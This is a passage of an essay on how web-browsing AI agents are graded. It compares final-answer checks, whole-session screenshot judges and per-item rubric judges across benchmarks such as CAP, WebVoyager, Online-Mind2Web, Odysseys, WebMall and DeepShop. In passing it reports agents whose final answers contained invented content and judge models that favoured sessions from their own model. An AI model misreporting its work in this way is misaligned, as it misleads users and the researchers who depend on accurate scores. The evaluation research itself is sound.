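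The second explanation plausibly accounts for the perfect rate. A person who met each of 11 independent requirements 81% of the time would meet all 11 only about 10% of the time. But it doesn't easily explain why people's partial score was only 35%. In the small tree above, one omission removes at most a third of the score, unless it is in a critical branch. Either people made more mistakes than the review suggests, or single omissions often zeroed large parts of the tree.

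Time pressure doesn't seem to be the main cause, since people spent an average of 16 minutes on a task. The formula can't fully explain the result either, because Mind2Web 2 uses the same one and people had a perfect rate of 54% there, spending 18 minutes per task. The difference must come from CAP's tasks, its generated scripts or how carefully the participants worked, and the published results don't separate these. The 10% is therefore better read as how often people produced an answer that met and documented every condition than as a measure of what they can do in a browser.

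Even some of the perfect scores are doubtful. Xu and colleagues had a person grade 100 answers, half from Comet and half from the human participants, and compared the verdicts with the judge's. The person and the judge agreed on 96 answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84. In all four disagreements, the judge passed an answer that the person rejected. The judge passed only 17 answers in total, so about a quarter of its passes were false positives, though with so few passes the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 47%. This false-positive rate matters more than the 96% agreement because the best agent on the benchmark scores 8%.

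Partial scores also depend on the judge. Xu and colleagues used four other models to rescore the answers from Comet, the human participants and the DeepSeek agent. Comet's score ranged from 39% to 48% and the human score from 26% to 35%, but the three ranked in the same order with every judge.

### What an answer can't show

The main objection to this method is that the judge has no access to the session. In the script-writing task, one critical item is that the agent sorted the papers by citation count, but the judge has only a list of papers with their citation counts and links. An agent could have remembered five famous papers, looked up each one and produced the same list without sorting anything.

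Xu and colleagues reply that an agent can't pass by taking shortcuts. Every required operation corresponds to a critical item, and the cited pages must support the claims in that item. The next step uses each site's results, so an agent that skips an early operation lacks what it needs later. The annotators who carried out the tasks also confirmed that there was no reliable way to avoid the target operations.

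Checking the final answer against its sources is a good defense against guessing. An agent that invents a film's rating will fail when the judge opens the page. The check also makes it hard to skip a whole site, since an agent can't find videos about the Getty's artworks without knowing which artworks are on display. Xu and colleagues also say that an answer found through a plain search or a direct web address will fail, but that doesn't follow, because a paper's page looks the same to the judge however the agent reached it. The judge can confirm from the page that the paper has 400 citations, but not that the agent sorted a list to find it.

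Someone who wants five well-cited papers gets a correct answer either way, but the score can mislead researchers who use it to infer how well an agent operates websites. On the items meant to test awkward actions, Comet scored 67% and people 35%, but Comet is unlikely to be nearly twice as good as graduate students at using sliders and menus. More likely, its long answers included more of the details that the scripts check for.

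In other tasks, whether the answer is correct depends on how the agent reached it. *SGR-BENCH* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested search agents on 100 tasks using specialized databases, where the right figures appear only with the right filters set. An agent might find an official statistic for the wrong region, period or population. Of 156 failed sessions reviewed, 65% failed because the agent lost track of the scope of its search or applied the wrong criteria. Only 10% failed because the agent put the final answer together badly. The best system scored 66% on individual values but only 43% on complete rows.

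Li and colleagues warn that grading only the answer can hide such errors. Their own benchmark grades only the answer, but it compares each row with a reference table, so a figure from the wrong year counts as wrong. A judge without a reference table might open the cited page, find the figure there and accept it. It would catch the mistake only if it was required to check the year and the page showed the year clearly. CAP's rule that answers must report the facts behind each condition works well for a rating or a video's length, which appears on the item's own page. It works less well for "the five most cited", which also depends on the items the agent left out.

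Relying on links can also lead a judge to reject a correct figure. On some sites, the web address doesn't record which filters the user set, so a judge that opens the link sees the default view. The folded sections that misled Gou and colleagues' judge are a similar problem. The method is therefore most reliable when each fact has its own page, as with the surgeons' profiles. But the user also wanted those profiles left open in separate tabs, and a judge can't tell from a list of ten correct links whether the agent did that.

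## The case for judging the recorded session against a checklist

The user in the Odysseys kitchen task wants a light green pot and a recipe for roasted Brussels sprouts, and doesn't know whether a dishwasher needs an air gap, a fitting that stops dirty water from flowing back. The agent must find a YouTube video about the air gap question, start playing it, and leave the video, the recipe and the pot open in separate tabs. Only YouTube can look up whether the video played, and an agent could summarize it in the final answer without playing it. A screenshot of the player would show whether the agent had played the video.

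Some researchers give the judge a recording of the whole session because a request with many parts leaves evidence throughout it, and some of that evidence is no longer on the screen at the end. Like checking the final answer, this method needs no access to the websites' databases and can handle requests with many acceptable results. But people take a long time to review a long session, so researchers have built model judges to do it.

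### Screenshots plus the final answer

He and colleagues built one of the first for WebVoyager. They considered the answers to only 22% of its tasks stable enough to list in full. The other tasks were open-ended, had many valid answers or depended on current information such as flight prices. People therefore looked through each session's screenshots and actions and decided whether the agent had succeeded. To automate this, He and colleagues gave the model GPT-4V the task, the agent's final answer and the last few screenshots, and asked for a verdict of success or failure. They varied the number of screenshots on 300 tasks that people had also marked:

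| Screenshots given to the judge | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa | Sessions the judge passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last one | 75.3% | 0.51 | 47.7% |
| Last two | 79.7% | 0.59 | 55.3% |
| Last three | 81.3% | 0.62 | 54.3% |
| All | 85.3% | 0.70 | 58.3% |

This is direct evidence for using the whole recording, since only the number of screenshots changed. The judge also passed more sessions when it was given all of them, probably because some of the evidence of success appeared early in the session. However, these sessions had at most 15 steps, so even the full set of screenshots was small.

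GPT-4V, the judge, was told to trust the screenshot if the final answer contradicted it, and to "choose to believe the content" if the answer contained something that no screenshot showed. The second rule makes some sense, because a screenshot captures only the visible part of a page. Its weakness is that an invented price usually doesn't contradict anything on the screen, so a judge following the rule would accept it.

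The choice of judge also affected the ranking. He and colleagues ran their agent with three models and had each model judge all the sessions. Each judge gave its highest score to the agent that ran on the same model. Claude 3 Opus passed 62% of its own sessions and 55% of the sessions from each of the two OpenAI models, while both OpenAI models ranked Claude last. Claude also agreed least with people, with a kappa of 0.60.

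### How WebVoyager scores became inflated

Xue and colleagues tested whether the scores near 90% on WebVoyager reflected real ability. They ran six agents on Online-Mind2Web and had at least two people judge each session, with a third to resolve disagreements. OpenAI's Operator succeeded on 61% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 on 56%. The other four scored between 28% and 31%. Among these four, Browser Use scored 30%, although its developers had reported about 90% on WebVoyager.

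That drop doesn't measure the inflation directly, because the tests also differed in setup and difficulty. Xue and colleagues started each agent on a given website, told it not to use Google Search, and allowed Browser Use only 25 steps. Their tasks were also harder. The one-search program solved about half of the sampled WebVoyager tasks, but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web and 3% of the hard tasks in that sample.

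Better evidence comes from running WebVoyager's judge on the new sessions, which people had already marked. The judge agreed with the human marks 74% of the time with GPT-4o and 79% with OpenAI's o4-mini, down from the 85% that He and colleagues had measured. A major cause was that the judge passed sessions in which the agent's final answer contained invented content. In one task, the user wanted Nissan and Honda cars for sale near Kentwood, Michigan. Browser Use replied that it had found some, but listed cars in Wisconsin and California. Browser Use's developers had obtained their score of about 90% with WebVoyager's judge, so Xue and colleagues suspect that such errors contributed to it.

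### Key points and selected screenshots

Xue and colleagues' replacement, WebJudge, works in three stages:

1. A model reads the task and lists its key points, which are the requirements the user stated. It must not add any of its own.
2. The model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance to the key points from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps those rated 3 or higher.
3. The model receives the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, and returns a verdict of success or failure.

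This list omits the agent's final answer because some agents don't return one, and because Xue and colleagues had seen invented answers mislead the earlier judge. They also argue that a judge that looks mainly at screenshots has less opportunity to favor text written by its own model.

Because WebJudge's input leaves out the agent's answer, it cannot detect when the agent misreports what it found. In one Online-Mind2Web task, for example, the user wants an estimate of the federal income tax on $158,500. An agent could bring up the right figure on the page and then report a different one. This matters little when the user only wants to reach a certain page, but many long sessions end with a written comparison or summary.

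WebJudge is strict about filters. If the user wants items under $50 and the agent sets the limit at $25, the session fails, even if every item on the screen would suit the user. The agent also fails if it types all the requirements into a search box, because the results may not meet them. Words such as "cheapest" normally require the agent to sort the list. A judge that reads only the final answer can't enforce these rules.

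Xue and colleagues compared WebJudge with WebVoyager's judge and with an older one that looks only at the final screenshot:

| What the judge sees | Agreement with people, using GPT-4o | Using o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Final screenshot only | 79.4% | 79.5% |
| All screenshots and the final answer (WebVoyager) | 73.9% | 78.7% |
| Selected screenshots and actions (WebJudge) | 83.6% | 85.7% |

WebVoyager's judge did worst here although it had every screenshot, so a judge with the whole recording still has to find the relevant parts and avoid being misled by the agent's account. Operator's sessions often had more than 100 screenshots. As these sessions grew longer, the two older judges agreed with people less, while WebJudge's agreement stayed fairly high up to 80 steps.

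Swapping the model inside WebJudge changed the kind of error it made. With GPT-4o, it passed more sessions than people did for all six agents, and with o4-mini it passed fewer for all six. The same pattern appeared on AgentRewardBench, a collection of 1,302 sessions from five other benchmarks, including WebArena and WorkArena. With o4-mini, 82% of the sessions that WebJudge passed were real successes, close to the 84% for the benchmarks' own coded checks, but it found only 48% of all real successes, against 56% for the coded checks. With GPT-4o, 74% of the sessions it passed were real successes, and it found 71% of all real successes.

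Rating every screenshot is expensive because each one takes a separate call to the model. Xue and colleagues trained a smaller model, WebJudge-7B, to select the screenshots, so each session needs only two calls to the larger model. This version's judgments matched people's 87% of the time.

The OSU NLP Group, which maintains Online-Mind2Web, keeps separate leaderboards for automatic and human scores. Mixing results from different tests would be misleading. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* tested 22 setups. The best used GPT-5 and scored 42%, well below the score human graders had given the older Operator. The harnesses differed, so this doesn't show that GPT-5 is worse at browsing.

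### From browsing histories to 200 tasks

WebJudge gives one verdict on the whole session. Jang and colleagues argue that such verdicts become unreliable when a request has many parts, and they designed Odysseys, released in April 2026, so that a judge could check each part separately.

Jang and colleagues began with the browsing histories of 248 people in the US and UK, recruited through the research platform Prolific. An application on each participant's computer read their Chrome history and used Chrome's own method to divide it into journeys, which are groups of pages visited for the same purpose. For each journey, the researchers asked the participant to pick the page that represented success, say whether they would want the task automated, describe it as they would to an AI tool, and judge whether it was possible.

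This produced 2,380 journeys, but a language model judged that 72% of the descriptions didn't match the pages. Some participants had written what they hoped to do, such as finding a good laptop, but had visited only one product page. The model corrected descriptions and the researchers then reviewed the journeys by hand, which left 696.

Most of these were short and used one site, so Jang and colleagues combined them. A program grouped similar journeys and drew 12 to 24 candidates from related groups. GPT-5.4 then chose some and arranged them into a single request. Each request had to use at least two websites and have one overall purpose, and at least 30% of the steps had to depend on an earlier result. The researchers inspected the requests and removed near-duplicates. The final benchmark has 90 composed tasks.

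The researchers wrote another 30 tasks based on their own needs. GPT-5.4 generated the remaining 80 by expanding single journeys into harder requests. For example, it could turn a search for Marriott hotels in Taiwan into a comparison of all the places to stay on a future trip. This process started again from all 2,380 journeys. GPT-5.4 rejected those it couldn't expand naturally and screened its own proposals in a separate pass, which left 567. People then reviewed the strongest proposals and kept 80.

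### One question at a time

The 200 tasks have 1,225 rubric items, or about six per task. GPT-5.4 drafted most of the items along with the tasks, and a researcher checked each one. Each item has a requirement and a description of how to verify it. In a task about winter driving risks, one item requires the agent to report the lowest temperature forecast for Syracuse, New York, over the next seven days.

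The judge, a preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, evaluates one checklist item per call. It receives the user's request for context, the item, the full list of actions and every screenshot in order. It then writes a short explanation and returns success or failure. Judging GPT-5.4's 93-step session on the surgeon task therefore takes six calls, one per item, each with the entire recording. WebJudge would need about 95 much smaller calls, most of them to rate screenshots.

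Jang and colleagues instruct the judge to ignore all other requirements and rely only on what the screenshots and actions show. As in WebJudge, the agent must apply a filter, and the filter's effect must be visible. The prompt doesn't list the agent's final answer as a separate input, although some checklist items require a summary. The judge probably receives the answer in the list of actions, since the researchers asked the Qwen models, which often stopped without a summary, to write one at the end.

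An item counts as met if any step in the session satisfies it, as Jang and colleagues explain on the benchmark's website. This works well when the agent has to find a temperature, but less well when it has to keep a page open, because the agent can get credit for a surgeon's profile that appears in a screenshot from step 20 even if it closed the profile at step 60. The description of how to verify an item can prevent this by specifying the final state.

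If a bot test or an "access denied" page prevents the agent from meeting a requirement, the agent fails that item, however sensibly it behaved. The score therefore measures outcome rather than process, and it can fall when a website tightens its defenses. This rule doesn't apply if the agent gets around the block, as Opus 4.6 did when it took the yoga schedules from an old archive.

### How well the judge agreed with people

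To test the judge, Jang and colleagues had people mark every rubric item in 120 sessions by Opus 4.6. They compared these marks with the rubric judge's verdicts and also ran Online-Mind2Web's judge, which gave one verdict per session.

| Judge | Cohen's kappa | Agreement | Share of passes that were correct | Share of real successes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-session judge | 0.508 | 75.2% | 84.2% | 69.6% |
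| Rubric judge, per item | 0.788 | 92.3% | 93.9% | 96.0% |
| Rubric judge, per task | 0.849 | 92.6% | 90.1% | 97.0% |

The per-task row compares perfect scores. Most of the rubric judge's lead comes from successes that the whole-session judge missed. For 120 sessions, the published rates imply that the whole-session judge marked about 21 successful sessions as failures, compared with two for the rubric judge. The false positives were closer, at about nine for the whole-session judge and seven for the rubric judge.

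The judge agreed with people at almost the same rate on whole tasks as on single items, so the higher kappa per task doesn't mean that it was more accurate on whole tasks. People passed about three quarters of the items but only a little over half of the sessions, so chance agreement is higher on the items, which lowers their kappa.

Errors on single items did surprisingly little damage to the verdicts on whole tasks. The judge failed 4% of the items that people had passed. If those errors were spread evenly, the judge would wrongly fail about 22% of perfect six-item sessions, but it wrongly failed only 3% of perfect sessions. Most of these errors must therefore have occurred in sessions that had failed on another item.

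Jang and colleagues write that the comparison covers all 1,225 items, but those are spread across 200 tasks, so the 120 labeled sessions would have only about 730. The labeled sessions seem to have been easier than the rest. The published rates imply that the judge gave about 58% of them a perfect score, compared with 44.5% for Opus 4.6 on the full benchmark. This may be because the 120 sessions came from the 90 composed and 30 handwritten tasks and left out the 80 that GPT-5.4 had made deliberately hard. If so, the study didn't test the judge on many of the longest and messiest sessions.

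All the labels also concern one agent, although the choice of judge affects how agents compare. Jang and colleagues scored the same sessions by three agents in both ways:

| | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed by the whole-session judge | 37.0% | 21.5% | 25.0% |
| Perfect rate with the rubric judge | 44.5% | 33.5% | 31.0% |
| Partial score with the rubric judge | 68.9% | 55.4% | 49.8% |

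Opus 4.6 leads in every row, but the order of GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 depends on the judge. They differ by only seven of 200 tasks with the whole-session judge and five with the rubric judge. Both judges scored the same sessions, so the reversal comes entirely from the scoring. Without human labels for either agent, we can't tell which order is right. The stricter rules about filters may lower GPT-5.4's score more because it often performs several actions before the next screenshot, which leaves less for a judge to see.

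The whole-session judge was not consistently stricter than the rubric judge. It passed 18% of the sessions by the much weaker Qwen-3.5-9B, whose perfect rate with the rubric judge was only 13.5%. A judge that gives one verdict on a long request may overlook a missing part, and asking a separate question about that part makes this less likely.

### Whether the comparison was fair

The way people marked the sessions may have favored the rubric judge. This is an inference from the study's design, which the study didn't test. The annotators had the rubric next to the recording and marked each item as passed or failed, so they judged success by the same checklist as the rubric judge.

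Suppose the user in the kitchen task asks for the recipe's cooking time, but the rubric leaves it out. If the agent never reports the time, the annotators and the rubric judge will pass the session anyway. The whole-session judge draws up its own key points from the request, so it might fail the session for the omission. The study would count that as an error, even though the user didn't get what they asked for. The strict rules about filters could cause similar disagreements. Such disagreements may explain some of the 21 good sessions that the whole-session judge seemed to miss.

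A fairer comparison would have a second group read the request, watch the session and give one overall verdict without seeing the rubric. He et al. and Xue et al. collected human verdicts on whole sessions, and their best model judges agreed with those verdicts about 85% of the time or slightly more. The 75% agreement in the Odysseys study could reflect longer tasks, a different judge model or the way people marked the sessions, and the published figures aren't enough to separate these explanations.

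The rubric judge's agreement with people on single items is much more certain than the size of its lead over the whole-session judge. Given the same narrow question about the same recording, people and the rubric judge agreed 92% of the time. That supports dividing a long request into parts, provided the parts together cover what the user wanted.

Other teams already compete on the benchmark. In May 2026, co-author Salakhutdinov (2026) congratulated Microsoft's Webwright on taking first place.

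### How natural the requests are

Jang and colleagues present the tasks as realistic requests based on what people do online. Each part of a composed task comes from someone's browsing, but GPT-5.4 combined the parts, so any one person may never have wanted the whole task. In one task, the user wants a green evening dress from Theory and matching shoes, then asks whether another company prints custom group T-shirts without a minimum order. In another, the user compares the monthly cost of leasing a Tesla in Los Angeles with renting a home at that price or living in a trailer.

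*GTA* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of a different benchmark, suggests that combining pages makes requests less natural. A language model generated its tasks by writing questions that require information from two related web pages. One task asks for the combined price of two pairs of football cleats, which few shoppers would want to know. Three annotators rated 20 tasks from each of three sets for complexity and realism, on a scale from 1 to 3. GTA's tasks were the most complex, with an average of 2.35, but the least realistic, at 1.53. AgentTrek's tasks, such as finding healthy dinner ideas, were the simplest and the most realistic, at 1.98 for realism. They were also generated automatically, so automation alone can't explain the difference.

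This is weak evidence about Odysseys because the samples were small and the annotators' kappa was only 0.3. Odysseys also starts from real journeys rather than from pairs of pages, and its designers reviewed every task. But Odysseys reports no realism ratings from outsiders. The participants could have provided some, since they had already indicated which of their journeys they would want automated.

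The benchmark also leaves out much of what people do in a browser. Jang and colleagues removed journeys that required logging in and designed the tasks to avoid making purchases or submitting forms. This protects the participants' accounts and avoids placing real orders. WebVoyager also excluded websites that require a login. An agent can do well on Odysseys without changing a booking, answering an email or paying for anything, so its score is little evidence of how it handles actions that are hard to undo.

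The clearest sign that the benchmark influenced the requests is that they ask for visible proof. After writing the tasks, the researchers had a language model rewrite them as messages to a computer-use agent. The model added specific websites and details, and things a judge could see, such as pages left open in tabs, items in a cart or products side by side. The finished requests average 272 words. One user wants a yoga studio's schedule kept visible "as proof of the class times", and another wants a page of technical documentation left open "as proof".

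Some users would want this, such as the patient choosing a surgeon or someone comparing a dress with a pair of shoes. Requests for proof also make scoring more reliable, because a screenshot can then show what the agent might otherwise only claim. But they add work that many people wouldn't ask for. If an agent correctly reports that the 5.5-quart pot comes in light green and then closes the page, it can fail a checklist item even though the user has learned which pot to buy.

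## What can be seen of open tabs, compared listings and maps

In one Odysseys task, the user wants to know whether leasing a Tesla Model 3 in Los Angeles is affordable. The agent must find the monthly payment, then at least three livable trailers under $10,000 on Craigslist, then a Zillow rental that costs about as much per month as the car. The user wants the Craigslist postings open in separate tabs, to look at the photos and confirm the trailers are still for sale, and the Zillow page left open to check its photos and map. An agent could do all of this and still leave little proof, because the screen shows only one page when the agent stops. The rentals it passed over are not visible, and the map may show a neighborhood but not the places that matter to the user.

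### Open tabs

Chrome shortens tab titles as more tabs are opened. In the surgeons task, ten profiles and a spreadsheet share the width of one window, and two profiles from the same hospital may have titles that begin with the same words. The last screenshot can therefore show that about eleven tabs are open, but not that ten of them contain the right profiles.

Chrome's debugging interface lists the title and full address of every open page, so a program could read the list when the agent stops and compare it with the links in the spreadsheet. This check needs access only to the computer running the browser, not to the hospitals' servers. Jang and colleagues run Odysseys on virtual machines they control, but they don't give their judge this list.

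A recording is better evidence of what the agent opened than of what it left open:

| Evidence | Did the agent open the page at some point? | Is the page open at the end? |
|---|---|---|
| Final screenshot | Only clear for the tab in front | Clear for the tab in front, with titles as hints about the rest |
| All screenshots | Yes, if the agent looked at the page | Only if the judge follows every later change to the tabs |
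| List of actions | Shows the click or typed address, but not whether the page loaded | Same difficulty as with the screenshots |
| Browser's tab list at the end | Misses pages the agent has closed | Yes, by address |
| Final answer | Weak evidence, since a link may come from a list of search results | No |

It is hard for a judge to follow every change to the open tabs. If an agent follows a link in the wrong tab and loses a surgeon's profile, the number of tabs stays the same and only one shortened title changes. To notice this, the judge would have to compare the row of tab titles across dozens of screenshots.

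The human labels for Odysseys don't show how often the judge misses such changes. The annotators marked whether the agent had satisfied each requirement "during the course of the trajectory", so they too could give credit for a page that the agent later lost. If a requirement specifies the final state instead, the tab list can show whether the agent met it.

A tab list gives each page's address but doesn't show what is on the page. The user who wanted a green evening dress also asked for matching shoes in size 9.5, with both product pages open to compare side by side. The shoe shop's page came up blank because its scripts failed. GPT-5.4 searched the page's source code for the size, confirmed that the shoes were in stock and worked out the direct address for that version. It scored 100%, although the product page never appeared on the screen. A user returning to that browser would probably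 have had a blank page to compare with the dress. A program that checked only the addresses would have missed the problem too. A reliable check would read the tab list and then take a screenshot of each tab.

Some requests don't specify which tabs to keep open. In a task about visiting all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums, the user wants schedule pages for "a few representative stops", at least a couple of hotel pages, and whichever comparison tabs are most useful. Code can count these tabs but can't determine which are most useful. The instructions for generating Odysseys' hard tasks address part of this problem by requiring GPT-5.4 to copy the request's quantities exactly into the rubric and not to add a number of tabs that the user never asked for.

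### How agents use tabs

Middle-clicking a link opens it in a background tab, which let Opus 4.6 keep its place in a list of results. Opus 4.6 did this 131 times across all its Odysseys sessions, or less than once per task on average, and GPT-5.4 did it 7 times. These counts exclude tabs opened in other ways, such as with a keyboard shortcut, so they don't show that GPT-5.4 kept fewer pages open.

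Opening a page in a background tab is convenient for the agent, but the next screenshot still shows the list of results, with one more tab title at the top of the window. If the agent never switches to the new tab, the recording shows the judge the click but not the page. GPT-5.4 can also return many actions in one step, in one case 24. If it opens a page and leaves it within the same step, the page may never appear in a screenshot.

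Some agents also can't handle many tabs well. Jang and colleagues tested only models trained for general computer use, because models trained purely for web navigation can't, for example, maintain several tabs. One of the models tested, Qwen-3.5-9B, often kept switching between tabs without finishing any part of the task. Raising its limit from 100 to 200 steps didn't help it complete any more of the 76 hard tasks in that comparison.

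Open tabs are a poor measure of progress. In a task about clinical trials, Opus 4.6 opened seven or eight pages on ClinicalTrials.gov, then switched to fetching the data with a Python program. It never filled in the document the user wanted, and it failed all seven rubric items.

### The cheapest listing

The Tesla task is to find the rental whose monthly price is closest to the lease payment. A judge can confirm one apartment's price from a single page, but to confirm that no other apartment is closer to the lease payment, it needs the prices of all the others. An agent that opens 5 of 40 listings can establish only that its choice is the closest of those five.

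Benchmarks that check the final answer mostly avoid requests for a superlative, such as the cheapest item. Gou and colleagues leave out most requests for the cheapest item. Xu and colleagues tell the model that writes CAP's tasks to prefer a range to a superlative, for example five AI models with over 10,000 downloads instead of the most downloaded one, because a website may not be able to sort by downloads. The change also makes the answer easier to check, since each AI model's page shows its download count. But many shoppers want the cheapest offer, and a benchmark without such requests can't test whether agents find it.

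*WebMall* (Peeters, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) kept such requests by using four simulated electronics shops, which the researchers built and filled with 4,421 offers from a large archive of real web pages. The shops differ in layout and categories, and the same product can appear under different titles. The researchers matched offers for the same product using manufacturers' part numbers and other product codes. Experts then wrote 91 tasks, such as finding the cheapest new white Xbox with at least 512 GB of storage, and recorded the addresses of the correct offers.

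The agent submits its addresses on a separate page, and a program compares them with the reference set. A task counts as complete only if the agent returns every correct offer and nothing else. The program also calculates precision, the share of the agent's offers that are correct, and recall, the share of the correct offers that the agent found. It can do this because the researchers know everything that was for sale.

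The current version of WebMall tests GPT-5.4 and the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 Plus with different views of the page. One is the accessibility tree, a text outline of a page's elements that browsers produce for screen readers. These are the completion rates for finding the cheapest product:

| What the agent received | GPT-5.4 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility tree | 54% | 54% |
| Accessibility tree and a notepad | 63% | 54% |
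| Accessibility tree and screenshots | 43% | 17% |
| Screenshots only | 37% | 3% |

The notepad let the agent store the offers it had found, which probably helped GPT-5.4 because it had to remember prices from one shop while it searched the next. Both models did worse at these tasks with screenshots, even when they also had the text. Each category has only about eight tasks, so a gap of a few points could easily be due to chance, but the low scores for screenshots alone are unlikely to be. GPT-5.4 had less trouble with buying, and with the accessibility tree it completed every task that only required adding a specified product to the cart or checking out.

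WebMall also shows that a judge would miss omitted offers if it only opened the links in the answer. In searches for all offers of a specific kind, GPT-5.4's best setup had a precision of 90% and a recall of 80%, so it left out correct offers more often than it included wrong ones. A judge opening its links would find nearly all of them correct. If a missing offer was the cheapest, the answer would be wrong even though every statement about the chosen product was true.

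### Prices that don't compare

Even with every listing in view, "cheapest" needs a definition. Suppose the Tesla costs $400 a month for 36 months, plus $3,600 at signing. With the signing payment spread over the lease, the car costs $500 a month, so a rental at $500 is a better match than one at $400. Fees can also change how apartments rank by price, and hotel websites may show a price per night or for the whole stay. The best deal can also depend on what else is in the cart. *AgenticShop* (2026) describes another benchmark, ShoppingBench, in which agents must maximize discounts and qualify for free shipping.

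Benchmarks also need a rule for ties. If two shops offer the same phone at the same lowest price, either offer would satisfy most buyers. Under WebMall's exact matching, an agent that returned only one of them would fail if the reference set contained both. A benchmark can avoid this by asking for all the cheapest offers or by accepting any one of them, as long as the request makes clear whether one is enough.

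Prices on live websites also change. If an agent correctly picks the cheapest apartment at noon and another apartment's rent drops below that price at one o'clock, a judge that opens the listings in the evening will find a cheaper option. A recording preserves the prices the agent saw, so here it is better evidence than the live page.

### Filters that did nothing

On a live shopping website, the most practical evidence that an item is the cheapest is a list of results sorted from lowest to highest price, with the right filters on. If the first result costs $120, the ones below it should cost at least that much, so the agent doesn't have to open them all. This works only if the filters and the sorting took effect.

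In *DeepShop*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this on Amazon's live website. They started with 50 shopping requests from earlier benchmarks and had GPT-4o write variations that added product attributes, filters such as a minimum customer rating, and sorting preferences such as lowest price. The final benchmark has 150 requests, 30 each for books, electronics, home goods, fashion and sports. GPT-4o judged attributes, filters and sorting separately, and an agent succeeded only if it met every part in the request. Browser Use had the highest overall success rate among the web agents, at 32%. It satisfied the filters in 34% of the requests that had them and the sorting preference in 31%.

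In one session, an agent tried to filter for cameras between $100 and $300 but couldn't drag the price slider. It clicked the "Go" button next to the slider anyway, which left the results unchanged. In the list of actions, this looks much like a successful use of the filter, but the screenshot taken afterwards would show that the range hadn't changed. Jang and colleagues' rule that a filter must visibly affect the results is aimed at this kind of mistake.

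DeepShop's judge is weak on this point because it uses an adapted version of WebVoyager's instructions, including the rule to believe anything in the final answer that doesn't appear in the screenshots. If an agent claims that its camera is the cheapest, the judge is instructed to accept the claim unless a screenshot shows a cheaper one. But an agent that never sorted the results is less likely to have such a screenshot.

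Lyu and colleagues report that the judge agreed with a person on 86% of 50 sessions by the WebVoyager agent. This is weaker evidence of the judge's accuracy than it seems, because the agent succeeded on only 16% of the benchmark according to the judge. If the sample had the same share of real successes, a judge that marked every session as a failure would have agreed with the person 84% of the time.

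For research products that don't show how they browse, people opened the links and checked the first recommended item. OpenAI Deep Research got the attributes right in 60% of the sampled requests but met all the requirements in only 30%. One user wanted the return policy for a navy blue floral dress in medium. Opening the links showed that the first led to a dress available only in large and extra-extra-large, although the answer treated the size as a match, and that two others led away from Amazon.

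### Cheap shoes on the last screen

A page can look correctly filtered when it isn't. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a model judge that searches a session for the evidence it still needs. In one recorded web session, the final screen showed cheap shoes, which suggested that the agent had done what the user wanted. But the accessibility tree showed that the agent was on a page of keyword search results instead of the shop's category page, and that the list included shoes above the price limit. The expensive ones were presumably further down the page, outside the screenshot.

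A judge that looked only at the last screenshot would have had little reason to doubt the result. A program that read every price on the page, or a model judge with the page's text, could have caught the error. A judge with the whole recording might also have caught it from an earlier screenshot, but only if the agent had scrolled down to the expensive shoes.

In this case, the text of each page is worth saving along with its screenshot because it gives a judge firmer grounds for more of its verdicts, but the gain in accuracy is less clear. On WebArena sessions, Sun and colleagues' judge could settle 33% of cases from screenshots alone and 75% when it also had the accessibility trees, but its accuracy was 80% either way. When it couldn't settle a case, it fell back on a quick first verdict, and those verdicts were apparently accurate enough to make up the difference. With the trees alone,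 it settled 85% of cases, but its accuracy fell to 77%, so the screenshots still held information that the text lacked.

### A closer park on the map

Sun and colleagues describe a similar error with a map. An agent using a phone had to choose a park, and its final answer read well, but a map on the screen 18 steps before the end showed a closer park than the one it chose. Two of the three simpler judges that looked at this session passed it. One of the three reads only the last three screenshots of a session, and the other two read at most six and eight, so they could easily have missed the map.

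The mistake would also be hard to find from the answer alone. A judge could open a page about the chosen park and confirm its name, address and opening hours. But as with the cheapest product, the answer wouldn't mention the better option, so the judge would have to search the map to discover that another park was closer.

Even the right screenshot may not show which place is closer. Two parks can look equally near on a map while a river or highway makes the walk to one much longer. Maps also leave out some places when zoomed out, so an area that looks empty may still contain a park. A screenshot of a planned route is better evidence because it shows the start, destination, mode of travel and travel time. Code can make the same comparison without an image if it has the coordinates of both parks and a route planner. The correct comparison still depends on whether the user meant distance in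 a straight line, on foot or by car.

The user in the Tesla task only wants to look at the Zillow map themselves, so a tab with the right listing is enough as long as the map loads. If the user had asked for a rental near a particular school, the agent would have had to find the school on the map or look up a route, and a screenshot of the listing's default map would not show that it had done either.

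### Reading charts

Xu and colleagues measured how well agents handled different parts of web pages in CAP. These were some of the lowest average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Operation | What it involves | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Value reading | Reading a number from its position on a chart | 0.000 |
| Node manipulation | Opening, selecting or dragging items in a branching list | 0.087 |
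| Expansion state awareness | Noticing whether a section of the page is open or folded | 0.092 |
| Date range selection | Choosing a start and an end date | 0.110 |

CAP lists six kinds of map action, including dragging the map and planning a route, and eight kinds of map reading, such as judging where two markers are relative to each other. None of the skills in the previous paragraph is a map skill, so the zero for charts doesn't mean that agents can't read maps. Charts and maps do both require agents to get information from positions in an image, though.

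Someone comparing hotels or flights needs prices for the same dates, and an agent that sets the wrong return date will compare the wrong prices. Google Flights was one of the hardest websites in CAP, with an average score of 0.048. Xu and colleagues suggest that sites like this are difficult because users have to filter, drag or hover before the relevant information appears. They contrast Google Flights with Wikipedia, where most of the information is plain text. But Wikipedia was also among the ten lowest-scoring websites, at 0.131, so page layout can't be the whole explanation.

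The score of exactly zero for reading chart values may be misleading. Xu and colleagues say that the agents tried to read the values and failed. However, CAP's judge is given only the answer and the pages it cites. Many charts show an exact number only while the mouse is over a particular point, so a judge that opens the page later won't see it. An agent could have read the number correctly and still failed because the judge couldn't confirm it. A recording with the number on the screen would show whether the agent had misread it or the judge had been unable to confirm a correct answer.

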